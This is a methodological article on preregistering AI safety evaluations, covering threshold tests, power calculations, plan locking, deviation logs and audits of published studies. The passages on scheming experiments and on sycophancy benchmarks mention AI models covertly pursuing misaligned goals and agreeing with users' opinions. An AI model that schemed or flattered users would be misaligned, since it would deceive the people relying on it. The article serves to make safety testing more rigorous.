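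Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. He wrote that it suits researchers looking for any effect at all, but that this study had an obvious main question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He thought the mistake was probably unintentional and called for a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test.

Marcus has a good case about the main question, but some of his evidence shows why it helps to choose the question beforehand. He stresses that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high-score threshold on the formulation task, compared with one of 25 without it. He chose this task from five after seeing the results. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise by chance about one time in six.

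OpenAI also argued that in a test for danger, a missed risk may do far more harm than a false alarm. This is a good reason to accept more false alarms than medicine does. But researchers need to set that tolerance before they see the data, because a company that sets it afterwards can choose one that makes the result look reassuring. OpenAI's report mentions no registered plan that would have fixed the tolerance in advance.

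In a more recent trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) registered the completion of three core tasks as the main outcome. They gave 153 beginners eight weeks of laboratory work. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The language-model group did better on one of the tasks, growing cells. The p-value for this difference, the probability of a gap at least that large if the models made no difference, was 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

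Without a registered plan, an author could have led with the second figure and claimed that AI helps beginners, or led with the main outcome and claimed that it doesn't. Hong and colleagues led with the registered outcome and labelled a later pooled analysis as post hoc. But registration could not make the trial more sensitive. Only nine people completed all three tasks, so the result is weak evidence that the models did not help.

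### Which studies gain most

Registration is most useful when a decision will depend on one result and the researchers already know how to measure it. Statisticians have reached a similar view about simulation studies, which test statistical methods on artificial data. As in AI evaluations, researchers can generate new data whenever they like. *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) argues that late-phase studies of mature methods tend to benefit more from registration than early studies of new ones. *Introducing the Simulation Studies Preregistration Template*, a COS interview with the template's developers, adds that registration matters particularly when a study will guide other people's choices.

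The table applies this reasoning to AI safety.

| Type of study | What authors could change after seeing results | Value of registration |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold test, which checks whether a model reaches a set level of danger | The threshold, the effort put into elicitation, the number of runs | High |
| Comparison of models | Which models, settings and judge to report | High |
| Trial with human participants | The main outcome, who counts as a participant, when to stop | High |
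| Test of a safeguard against a fixed set of attacks | Which attacks to include, what counts as a breach | High once the attacks are fixed |
| Open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a system however they can | The scope, the budget, which failures to report | Moderate, mainly as a record of effort |
| Demonstration that a behaviour can occur | How to describe the behaviour and how common it seems | Low |

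Threshold tests have the highest priority for preregistration because a release may depend on them and because elicitation has no natural end. A developer that wants a low score can stop improving its prompts while the model is still below the threshold, and a critic who wants a high score can continue until the model crosses it. Both can describe their final setup honestly, so unless they committed to a stopping point beforehand, readers can't tell that the result decided when the work stopped.

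Human trials also benefit from preregistration because they cost too much for almost anyone to repeat. Model comparisons cost less to repeat if the models are public, but rerunning a published comparison will probably give the same result, and it won't tell the reader anything about the comparisons the author dropped.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests a way to stop researchers from registering a plan after they have found the result. The researcher registers the whole procedure, then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody outside its developer could have tried beforehand. With the models in the study, the median wait would have been about ten days.

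Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In one, models judged which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories. The researchers tried 11 setups and counted a manipulation as successful if the model favoured the second day at least 53% of the time instead of 50%. In 32 of 44 such cases (73%), the false effect disappeared on the next model. In the registered part of the study, which covered both tasks, it disappeared in six of seven cases.

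The food result is weak evidence that the protocol would stop a carefully engineered effect. With only 100 diary pairs, a score of 53% can easily arise by luck. By a count from the paper's results, about 24% of all valid combinations of model and setup reached 53%, and 27% of those that had reached it did so again on the next model. Reaching 53% on one model therefore barely predicted reaching it on the next, as one would expect if most of these false effects were noise. The protocol is still useful because testing on a new model filters out lucky results, much as testing on a new sample does.

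A developer deciding whether to release a model can't test another company's next model instead, but it can register its threshold test before its own model finishes training.

### The case against registering early work

Early in a project, researchers often don't know what they are looking for. Jessica Hullman's *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a trial of a registration form with six doctoral students in machine learning. One realised that his earlier work, which identified behaviours in transformers (the kind of model behind today's chatbots), would have been hard to register because it was exploratory. A plan for such work would either be too vague to constrain anyone or soon go out of date.

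Another risk is that readers will treat registration as a seal of quality. When asked what they would have done about a disappointing score, half of Hullman's students described steps that could have compromised the test if unreported, such as adjusting the model and reusing the test data. The researchers had already explained the form's purpose and walked them through it. Hullman concludes that registration remains "an honor system", and she is wary of relying on it too heavily.

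Another objection, which Vaccaro quotes from Horton and colleagues, is that registration may have little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easier to try many variations without disclosing them. How much registration adds depends partly on whether outsiders can run the experiment. If the model is public and the test takes a minute, sceptics can try their own variations, so registration adds less than when only the developer can run the model.

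The most serious objection to preregistration in safety work is that it causes delay. Someone who finds that a widely used model helps with a dangerous task should warn the developer immediately, not write a plan and start again. Vaccaro's proposal accommodates such cases by allowing unregistered exploration as long as authors label it as such. Under the proposal, authors who later register a test should also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

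The sensible order is to explore freely and then register a short test of whatever turned up. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) roughly followed this order and acknowledged that small exploratory tests had informed its registered hypotheses, which made the predictions less novel. A registered follow-up test is easy to run on a public model, so authors who want to make a general claim have little excuse for skipping it.

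### What an existence claim should report

One verified example is enough to show that a model can do something, and registering the search in advance would not make the example more convincing. The risk is that readers will take it as evidence that the model tends to do so. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, see this risk in research on scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language.

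In the best-known anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Nobody could judge this apparent new phrase without knowing how many other combinations she had produced. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

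Summerfield and colleagues point to a similar weakness in some scheming experiments, where researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then watched it break rules. They argue that striking examples need control conditions, such as the same test without the pressure in the instructions. They accept that scheming may be a real danger and that releasing preliminary findings early can be useful.

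A paper claiming that a model can show a behaviour should state how many attempts the researchers made, including those with prompts they abandoned, and how many produced the behaviour. These counts matter because a behaviour that occurs on average once in 1,000 independent runs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 runs. The resulting transcript could look identical to one from a model that behaves that way half the time.

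Even a full count doesn't give the rate in ordinary use, because testers keep changing their prompts to make the behaviour more likely. They can fairly estimate the rate for one prompt by fixing its wording and running it again, for example 100 times, without counting the run that first caught their attention. The number of attempts matters just as much when testers report that they didn't find a behaviour. If 300 independent attempts all fail to produce it, its true rate under those conditions could still be about 1%, and a determined attacker may try other conditions.

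## Writing and locking an evaluation plan

The more specific a registered plan is, the more it constrains its authors. A plan to "test whether the new model is safe" rules out almost nothing. If the plan gives the model version, the prompts, the scoring rule and the result that would count as a failure, the authors can adjust much less after they see the results.

Vaccaro's template is a form for experiments on AI agents, and most of its fields cover choices that an author could adjust to get a result. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers a whole evaluation project in six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase and add a final report at the end of the sixth. Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to five existing studies and a hypothetical one. These examples show that quite different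 evaluations fit their template, but nobody yet knows whether using it makes results more reliable.

They also ask for a great deal, including a glossary and a map of stakeholders. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues instead that a preregistration should contain only what helps readers separate confirmatory from exploratory analysis. Data Colada's approach is the right one for registration, because a reader who has to search forty pages for the primary outcome will probably give up. A two-page plan, with the prompts and code in an appendix, should suit most evaluations.

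### Filling in the fields

The plan should open with the claim under test and the decision that depends on it. Carro and colleagues treat these separately because many evaluators start with what to measure and never state why. Once a plan states that a company will use the result to decide on a release, the company will find it awkward to call the study exploratory after a bad score.

Official guidance supports starting this way. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its practices are voluntary and preliminary, and they begin with defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, before running the tests and reporting the results. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Britain and the European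 Union, built on that draft in 2026. Their *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* says evaluators need to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything.

Fixing only an objective in advance is much weaker than fixing a decision rule. An evaluator who set out to "assess the risk of cyber misuse" can see a score of 40% and then decide whether it is alarming. The International Network considers preregistration best practice, and also describes it as including approval of draft reports before evaluators start setting up the model. Writing a draft with blanks for the numbers is a good test of a plan, because its authors soon notice if they don't know which number belongs in the headline.

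The model field needs the exact version identifier, the date of access and the service that runs the model. The service matters because, as the International Network warns, two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For models that anyone can download, Vaccaro also asks for a fingerprint of the file and details of any compression.

Evaluators should test with the safeguards on and with them off whenever the developer allows it, because either result alone is easy to misread. Suppose a model gives real help with 2% of dangerous requests when its safeguards are on. If the figure is 3% with them off, the model probably can't do much harm. If it is 60%, the safeguards are preventing most of that help, and anyone who gets around them has a dangerous tool. A developer that published only the 2% would be telling the truth, but readers couldn't tell which case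 applied. Publishing only the 60% would make a well-protected product look unprotected. The plan should state which decision each result will inform. The score with safeguards on is relevant to what ordinary users will get, and the score with them off is relevant to how carefully the company must guard the model against theft and misuse.

The plan should include all prompts word for word, including any standing instructions. It should also set an elicitation budget that states how many hours, tokens and attempts the evaluators will use, and list the techniques they will try. Evaluators who compare models also have to decide what to keep the same. The International Network wants the same scoring for every model but accepts different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. In that case, evaluators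 can give each model the same tuning budget instead of the same wording.

Specifying the number of runs is of little use without a rule for combining their results. A model that gives a harmful answer on 10% of attempts will give at least one harmful answer in a set of ten attempts 65% of the time. A paper could report either figure as the model's "failure rate".

If a judge model does the scoring, the plan should specify the model's version, its full prompt and a procedure for handling refusals and disagreements. Zhang's experiment with twelve judge prompts showed that rewording alone can change a score substantially. The International Network advises evaluators to check the judge against human ratings on a representative sample.

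Exclusions deserve more care in safety tests than they usually get. A refusal counts as a missing answer in a maths test, but in a test of harmful requests it is a result, and often the desired one. Thomas and colleagues registered a rule to rerun each invalid answer once with identical settings, drop it if it was still invalid, and discard any model with more than half its answers invalid. A safety evaluator should set a much lower limit than half, because the missing answers may not be a random sample.

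The primary outcome should be one number, and the decision rule should cover every value it could take, including the inconclusive ones. Vaccaro points out that the rule can be an estimate with an interval, or a threshold, as well as a significance test. Authors who want to try several prompts or models can register the whole set and the method for combining the results, then report all of it. For a safety claim, the worst result is often a better summary than the average, because attackers can choose their own wording.

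Finally, the authors disclose their pilot history: how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before settling on the registered one. This is legitimate, but the researcher may have kept that prompt because it gave the expected answer. Carro and colleagues place pilot tests after registration and let evaluators adjust the protocol afterwards if they document the changes. Running the pilot first, as in Vaccaro's example, works better here. When a pilot takes an afternoon, authors can finish it before registering and include what they learned in the plan. If they need a pilot after registering, they can state in the plan how its results will change the study. For instance, Vaccaro suggests switching to harder items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

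Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol does not suit very short deadlines or routine tests with settled methods, both of which are common before a model's release. A developer that runs the same test on every new model could register the plan once and cite it each time, changing only the version number.

### A worked plan

To continue the invented example, suppose Corvane wants to replace its current model, Corvane 4, with Corvane 5, and asks Tarnwick whether Corvane 5 gives harmful answers more often.

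| Field | Tarnwick's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision | Corvane 5's rate of harmful answers is less than 5 percentage points above Corvane 4's. Unless the test supports this, Corvane will strengthen the safeguards before release. |
| Models | Corvane 4, version of 3 March 2026, and Corvane 5, release candidate 2. Corvane will change neither during the test. |
| Safeguards | On for the primary outcome. Tarnwick will repeat the test with them off and report that result separately. |
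| Prompts | The 700 harmful requests in the appendix, the same for both models. |
| Elicitation | Default settings and no attempts to get around the safeguards, so the claim covers ordinary use only. |
| Runs | One answer per request. |
| Scoring | Two people score each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and a third settles disagreements. A judge model's scores are a secondary outcome; the appendix gives its version and prompt. |
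| Exclusions | Refusals count as harmless. Tarnwick will rerun blank or cut-off answers once, then exclude them. More than 20 exclusions for either model make the test inconclusive. |
| Primary outcome | Corvane 5's rate of harmful answers minus Corvane 4's, with a 95% confidence interval. |
| Decision rule | If the top of the interval is below 5 points, the test supports the claim. If not, it doesn't. If the bottom is above zero, Tarnwick will report an increase in either case. |
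| Pilot history | 40 other requests, run on Corvane 4 only, and three drafts of the scoring guide. |

The 700 requests come from a power calculation. Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it really exists. Suppose that Corvane 4 answers 10% of such requests harmfully, and that Tarnwick wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent prompts per model is then

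n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, small differences take many prompts to detect. A rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 prompts per model. The formula treats the two models' answers as unrelated, but here both models answer the same requests. Comparing them request by request usually takes somewhat fewer prompts, so 680 is a cautious figure. Tarnwick's other 20 prompts allow for exclusions.

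Tarnwick could also get 680 answers by running 68 prompts ten times each, but those answers would not be independent, because a model tends to answer the same prompt in much the same way. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, the 680 answers carry about as much information as 124 independent ones. Repeated runs are good for measuring how much a model varies on one prompt, but they are a poor substitute for more prompts. Another NIST document, AI 800-3, recommends generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can account for this kind of grouping. NIST tested these methods on 22 language models and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

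Sample size also affects how evaluators should divide their test items. The International Network suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final test, with no overlap. It lists reporting a score on the tuning items among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. At those percentages, a final set of 680 items would require 2,300 to 3,400 items in total, which few evaluators have. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and cares more about absolute numbers, so it makes sense to set aside enough items for the final test first and tune on the rest.

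Tarnwick uses human scorers for its primary outcome because a mediocre judge would roughly double the number of prompts needed. If a judge missed 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, true rates of 10% and 15% would appear as 12.5% and 16.25%. The gap would shrink from 5 points to 3.75, and detecting it would take about 1,370 prompts per model. Human scorers also make mistakes, but two people can read 1,400 answers in a few days. With a larger test, Tarnwick would have little choice but to use a judge and plan for its errors.

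### When a test finds nothing

If Tarnwick ran only 100 prompts per model, its test would miss a rise in harmful answers from 10% to 15% about four times in five, so it would probably find no significant difference whether or not the new model was worse. A company that wants to report "no significant increase in harmful answers" can therefore improve its chances by running a small test.

To support a claim of no important difference, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. They can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. A safety evaluator usually needs to know only whether the new model is less safe by more than the margin. Statisticians call this one-sided version a noninferiority test. Tarnwick's rule is a noninferiority test with a margin of 5 points.

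Suppose Corvane 4 gives 70 harmful answers out of 700 and Corvane 5 gives 77. The increase is 1 point, with an interval from −2.2 to 4.2. Corvane 5 passes with a margin of 5 points but would fail with a margin of 3, so the margin has to be in the plan. It can't be calculated from a formula, because it depends on how much extra harm people will accept. If users send a million such requests, a 5-point increase means 50,000 more harmful answers. The 5-point rule is still fair to Corvane, because if the two models are equally safe, 700 prompts give Corvane 5 about an 88% chance of passing.

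Results of zero need the same caution. After zero failures in 300 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the result then applies only to attempts like the ones in the test.

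### Ways to lock the plan

Once the plan is complete, its authors need to prove later that they haven't changed it.

| Method | What it proves | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | The plan existed on that date, and anyone can compare it with the paper | Run the test first and register afterwards, or register many plans and cite one |
| Embargoed registration | The same, but only once the embargo ends | File many plans and publish before readers can see the others |
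| Deposit with a third party | The plan existed on that date, if readers trust the holder | Choose a friendly holder, or leave different plans with different holders |
| Registered report | Reviewers approved the plan, and the journal accepted it provisionally | Run the test secretly beforehand, or withdraw the paper after a bad result |
| Published hash of a private plan | This exact file existed on that date | Publish many hashes and reveal one plan, or reveal none |

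A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same string. Tarnwick could publish the hash on a dated page that it doesn't control and keep the plan private. When it releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The file should include some random text, or a reader could work out a short plan by testing guesses against the hash. Tarnwick also has to keep the original file, because saving it in another format can change the hash.

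Even when the prompts are hazardous, evaluators rarely need to hide the whole plan. Tarnwick can register the plan publicly and publish only a hash of the prompt file, so readers know from the start what the study will measure and what result would count against the model. Carro and colleagues also allow evaluators to remove sensitive details before registering, or to register privately with a trusted third party or review board.

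The easiest way to cheat with most of these methods is to lock many plans and reveal only the one that worked. Locking twenty plans for twenty different outcomes and revealing one creates the same problem as running twenty tests and reporting one. Registries have some defences. Thomas and colleagues report that AsPredicted, a registration site with a short form, flags and blocks near-duplicates, and that the Open Science Framework (OSF), a larger site, makes registrations public after an embargo. Data Colada describes another defence, bundling registrations filed within days of each other so that each links to the rest. A bare hash has no such protection. An evaluator who uses hashes should number them in one public list and promise a date for opening every plan on it. Readers can then see if plan 7 is open while plans 1 to 6 are still closed, and ask why.

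None of the five methods proves that the authors hadn't already seen the results. Vaccaro's form requires them to attest that data collection has not begun, which makes lying riskier but doesn't prevent it. For an unreleased model, the developer can provide better evidence by giving the evaluator access only after registration and confirming the date. A developer testing its own model can't do this because it had access all along, but it could ask an outside group to write the final prompts and hold them until the plan is public.

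Registered reports offer some protection of a different kind. Authors send a journal their plan and run the study only after provisional acceptance. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* notes that this approach echoes an earlier remedy for publication bias in parapsychology research. If the reviewers ask for changes, results from a secret earlier run no longer match the approved study. Carro and colleagues argue that even minor required changes can deter people from registering finished work. The journal has also agreed to publish whatever the results show, which no registry can promise. But review takes time, and Corvane won't delay a release for months while referees discuss the scoring guide. Registered reports therefore suit slow studies, such as trials with human participants, better than tests before a release.

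### Registering for the next model

To guard against secret runs before registration, the 2026 proposal by Thomas and colleagues has researchers test the first eligible model released after they register. The eligibility rule must be precise enough for a stranger to apply, or the researchers could still pick among new releases. In their own study, Thomas and colleagues accepted mid-tier conversational models from four companies and excluded small and special-purpose versions. They registered on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later.

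As well as the food diaries, they gave models 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and asked which ones an AI had written. The right answer was none. They counted a manipulation as successful if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI. In 17 of 23 such cases (74%), the false effect disappeared on the next model, close to the 73% in the diary task. In the registered run, the one manipulation that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

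In the peer-review task, unlike the diary task, a false effect on one model helped to predict one on the next. By a count from the published results, the false effect reached 3% in about 12% of all valid combinations of model and setup, but setups that had reached 3% on one model did so again on the next 26% of the time. Some manipulations therefore seem to have carried over between models, particularly setups that presented ten reviews at once. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only 23 cases, but it suggests that the protocol is better at removing lucky results than at stopping a manipulation that exploits a weakness common to many models.

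Thomas and colleagues also tested a more calculating researcher, who registered either the setup with the strongest false effect on the latest model or the one that had worked on the most models so far. The effect still disappeared at least 60% of the time. The protocol did not seem to suppress true effects. When Thomas and colleagues built real differences of various sizes into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second test of the same model did. Waiting for a newer model without registering offers much less protection, because at least one manipulation still worked on four of the six models released after registration, and an author could search for one that did.

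The protocol suits claims about language models in general, such as whether they show anchoring, but it fails when the question concerns one particular model. If Tarnwick registered a test of Corvane 5 and then ran it on a competitor's next release, the score would be evidence only about the competitor's model. A difference between the two models' scores also would not show that an earlier result on Corvane 5 was a fluke, since models differ in how safe they are, and Tarnwick's purpose is to measure those differences.

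Tarnwick can keep the principle by using new prompts instead of a new model. It would register the method for producing the prompts, and after the registration date have someone write them or draw them at random from a large collection. The authors still could not have seen the results before registering, because the test would not yet have existed.

### Logging deviations

Almost every evaluation departs from its plan, for example when a provider withdraws the judge model, a server fails, or an answer arrives in an unexpected format. Vaccaro and Carro and colleagues accept deviations as long as authors disclose and explain them. Authors should record each deviation when it happens, because a list compiled while writing the paper tends to omit changes that seemed obvious at the time.

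An entry recording a change to the plan needs the date, the original rule, the new rule and the reason. It should also state who had seen which results, since a change made before anyone had seen them is much less suspicious than the same change made afterwards. Carro and colleagues let evaluators explore the data and revise the analysis plan before running the main analysis, provided they give a written rationale. The revised analysis may well be better, but by then it is exploratory. Evaluators should label it that way and, where possible, report the result under both rules.

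Tarnwick's log might contain this entry:

> 9 October 2026, 15:10. The plan excludes answers that the length limit cuts off twice. Corvane 5 gave 11 such answers, and all were already harmful when they stopped. We propose to count them as harmful. The scorers have read the answers, but nobody has calculated either model's rate. We added the results on 12 October. The increase is 1.2 points (interval −2.1 to 4.4) under the registered rule and 2.6 points (interval −0.7 to 5.9) under the new rule.

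Corvane 5 passes under the registered rule and fails under the new one. Tarnwick should report the registered result first and print the other beside it. If Tarnwick switched rules without saying so, Corvane could fairly point out that Tarnwick campaigns for outside testing and gains from a failure. Corvane also needs to see the second result, because otherwise it might release the model without knowing that the pass depended on leaving out 11 harmful answers.

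## Checking a report against its registered plan

Tarnwick's log would be of little use if nobody compared the published report with the registered plan. The comparison takes more patience than expertise, and the best guide to it comes from medicine. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a standard under which authors report every planned outcome and explain any change.

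### How to make the comparison

The reader should start with the registration number or link in the paper, and also search the registry for other plans by the same authors, in case they filed several. The reader should then compare the plan's date with the start of the study. To find the outcomes planned before each trial began, Goldacre and colleagues looked first for a protocol (a trial's full plan) from before that date, and used the registry entry if no such protocol was public. If the researchers had edited the entry, Goldacre's team used the last archived version from before the trial started. The current entry isn't enough, because someone may have changed it to agree with the results. For an AI evaluation, the reader should compare the plan's date with that of the first test run, which transcripts or the developer's access records can show.

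The reader then lists every planned outcome and looks for each one in the paper and its appendices. Small differences matter. In one hepatitis trial, the researchers planned to report how many patients had no detectable virus four weeks after treatment. The paper instead gave the figure for the fourth week of the twelve-week treatment, and editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* mistook the two for the same outcome. An AI evaluator could similarly switch between the rate of harmful answers per attempt and the rate per set of ten attempts.

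Checking each outcome in the paper against the plan catches additions. Authors should label any outcome that appears only in the paper and any primary outcome that has become secondary. Goldacre and colleagues accepted every change that authors declared, whatever the reason. Readers of a safety evaluation should judge the reason too, by asking who had seen which results when the authors made the change and whether the paper also gives the result under the original rule.

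All this took between one and seven hours per trial, and at least three members of the team reviewed each outcome.

### What COMPare found

The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes. They reported 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones without declaring them, more than five per trial. The team wrote a correction letter for each of the 58 trials (87%) with an undeclared discrepancy.

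| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5, all online and some in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

One missing secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter, and the team did not estimate how much each discrepancy changed a trial's message, so the 87% is not the share of trials with wrong conclusions. Thirteen trials left a primary outcome unreported, which is more serious. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of earlier work on outcome switching, which included eight studies that looked at its effect. In those studies, switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

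The *New England Journal* replied that it did not have space for every planned outcome and that interested readers could make the comparison themselves. Yet according to the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, the Oxford group behind the project, the journal's authors had reported 65 unplanned outcomes and declared two of them. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries a matter for the people who run the registries. *The Lancet* left its authors to answer and gave no view of its own. The *BMJ* published a formal correction for one trial.

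The editors of *Annals* objected most strongly, writing that planning in advance is important but "not an altar at which to worship", because plans can be wrong. They can, but the project accepted every change that a paper declared, so the objection does not apply to it. The editors also preferred protocols to registry entries, although none of their five trials had a public protocol dating from before the trial began. One paper listed its protocol as available on request, but when the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* then corrected the paper's statement on data sharing.

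Goldacre and colleagues learned of two coding mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they had identified. They disclosed that two of the researchers had worked with the *BMJ* on a transparency campaign, and they labelled two outcomes they had added to their own plan.

These journals had editors, a published standard and a letters page, yet most letters had no effect. System cards have no letters page where a reader can report a mismatch. Preprints are better in one respect, because their authors can correct them at any time.

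### A study of safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is a good paper to practise on because its author, David Gringras of Harvard, registered a plan, published a list of deviations from it, and revised the paper heavily between March and October 2026. He tested whether scaffolds, the software that developers wrap around a model, change the model's scores on safety benchmarks.

Six models answered questions directly and under three scaffolds. ReAct has the model reason in steps, and the multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each one separately and combines the answers. The questions tested for social bias, untruthfulness, badly judged refusals and sycophancy, meaning here agreement with whatever opinion the user expressed. The October version analyses 60,112 scored answers.

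Gringras registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points in either direction. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, and both 90% confidence intervals lay inside the margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions. Part of that drop probably comes from the test, because the calls that answered the separate parts rarely included the multiple-choice options. In a follow-up on two of the benchmarks, restoring the options recovered 40–91% of the loss for four models and none of it for a fifth.

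The two reassuring results match the plan but are easy to misread. The multi-agent scaffold lowered scores on the bias questions by 7.6 points and raised them on the truthfulness questions by 4.1, so these changes partly cancel in the average. When Gringras compared the scaffolds with direct answers on each benchmark separately, only four of the twelve comparisons met the 2-point margin.

His list of deviations has nine entries. The table gives the ones that a reader would most want to examine.

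| Registered | Done | Likely importance |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | Six, with Mistral Large 2 added before unblinding | Small for map-reduce, whose effect is about −7.5 points without Mistral. The other two effects shrink to about a quarter of a point |
| Answers of up to 2,048 tokens under scaffolds | A limit of 1,024 everywhere, by mistake | Could cut off long answers and make scaffolds look worse |
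| A regression with a separate baseline for each question | A simpler regression that groups errors by question | Too small to explain 7 points, but could matter for the weaker results |
| About 1,000 to 2,000 alternative analyses | 18 main ones and 384 exploratory ones | Small for map-reduce, which lowered safety in all 18 |
| One round of criticism in the multi-agent scaffold | Marked "resolved" | Unclear |

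The figures that exclude Mistral are calculated from the paper's results for each model. In the last row, the March version described up to two rounds of criticism, while the October version describes one, which matches the registered plan. It is unclear from the word "resolved" whether Gringras reran the test or corrected a wrong description.

The list omits some changes between the two versions of the paper. In March, Gringras described a second registered experiment as a confirmatory trial on new questions. In October, he reported that all 600 of its questions also appear in the main dataset and that he had not applied the registered tests, so he now calls its results descriptive. The total number of answers fell from 62,808, partly because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered the sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro. The prediction that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce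 sycophancy changed from disconfirmed to confirmed. He deserves credit for publishing these corrections, but readers who saw only the March version would have trusted the registration too much.

The sycophancy questions had an earlier problem too. The first set asked models about their own design, for instance whether they use a technique called self-attention, which tests factual knowledge rather than resistance to pressure from a user. Gringras kept those questions as a control unrelated to safety and added a new set of opinion questions through an addendum to the registration. He was right to make the change, because the original questions would have produced a sycophancy score that didn't measure sycophancy. But he had already begun collecting data, and the list of deviations doesn't mention the swap. A reader should check whether he filed the addendum before collecting the first answers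 to the new questions.

The paper's most striking result is exploratory. Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 matched questions. When models had to write their own answers, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 34% to 53%, and the share of unbiased answers from 94% to 99%. He fixed the design before collecting the data but labels the study exploratory because he thought of it after seeing the map-reduce results. The comparison also changes both the question format and the scoring method, since an answer key scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones.

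Scoring is the best example of why a registered plan is useful. Gringras had registered a judge model for the questions about refusals, but an earlier version of the paper instead used a rule that looked for typical refusal phrases. He later returned to the judge and compared the two methods on five exploratory findings. The phrase rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. It classified 39% of the intermediate steps under scaffolds as leaking information, compared with 4% for the judge. Either method would have looked reasonable in a methods section, but the plan gave readers grounds to object to the switch.

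Registering the plan did not remove a conflict of interest in the test software. Gringras built the software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, so its prompts and answer-extraction methods may favor Opus. He discloses this and repeats the main analysis without Opus. Map-reduce still lowers safety, by 5.6 points, but the effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. This analysis can't show whether the software is fair to the other models, and he accepts that testing this requires a replication with software built using a different model. Opus was also used to check the judge's scores. In March he wrote that it never scored its own answers, but in the October version he reports 663 records in which it did.

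### Trials of AI help in biology

OpenAI reported no registered plan for its 2024 trial with biology experts and students, so readers have nothing to check the report against. Hong and colleagues registered their 2026 laboratory trial, and they say the main outcome in the paper is the one in the plan.

The registry entry is stronger evidence of the original plan than the authors' account. A reader following the COMPare method would list every secondary outcome in the entry and check whether it specifies the attendance cut-off behind the significant result for growing cells. The result deserves some weight if the cut-off was planned, but if the authors chose it afterwards, the result is only a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

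### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

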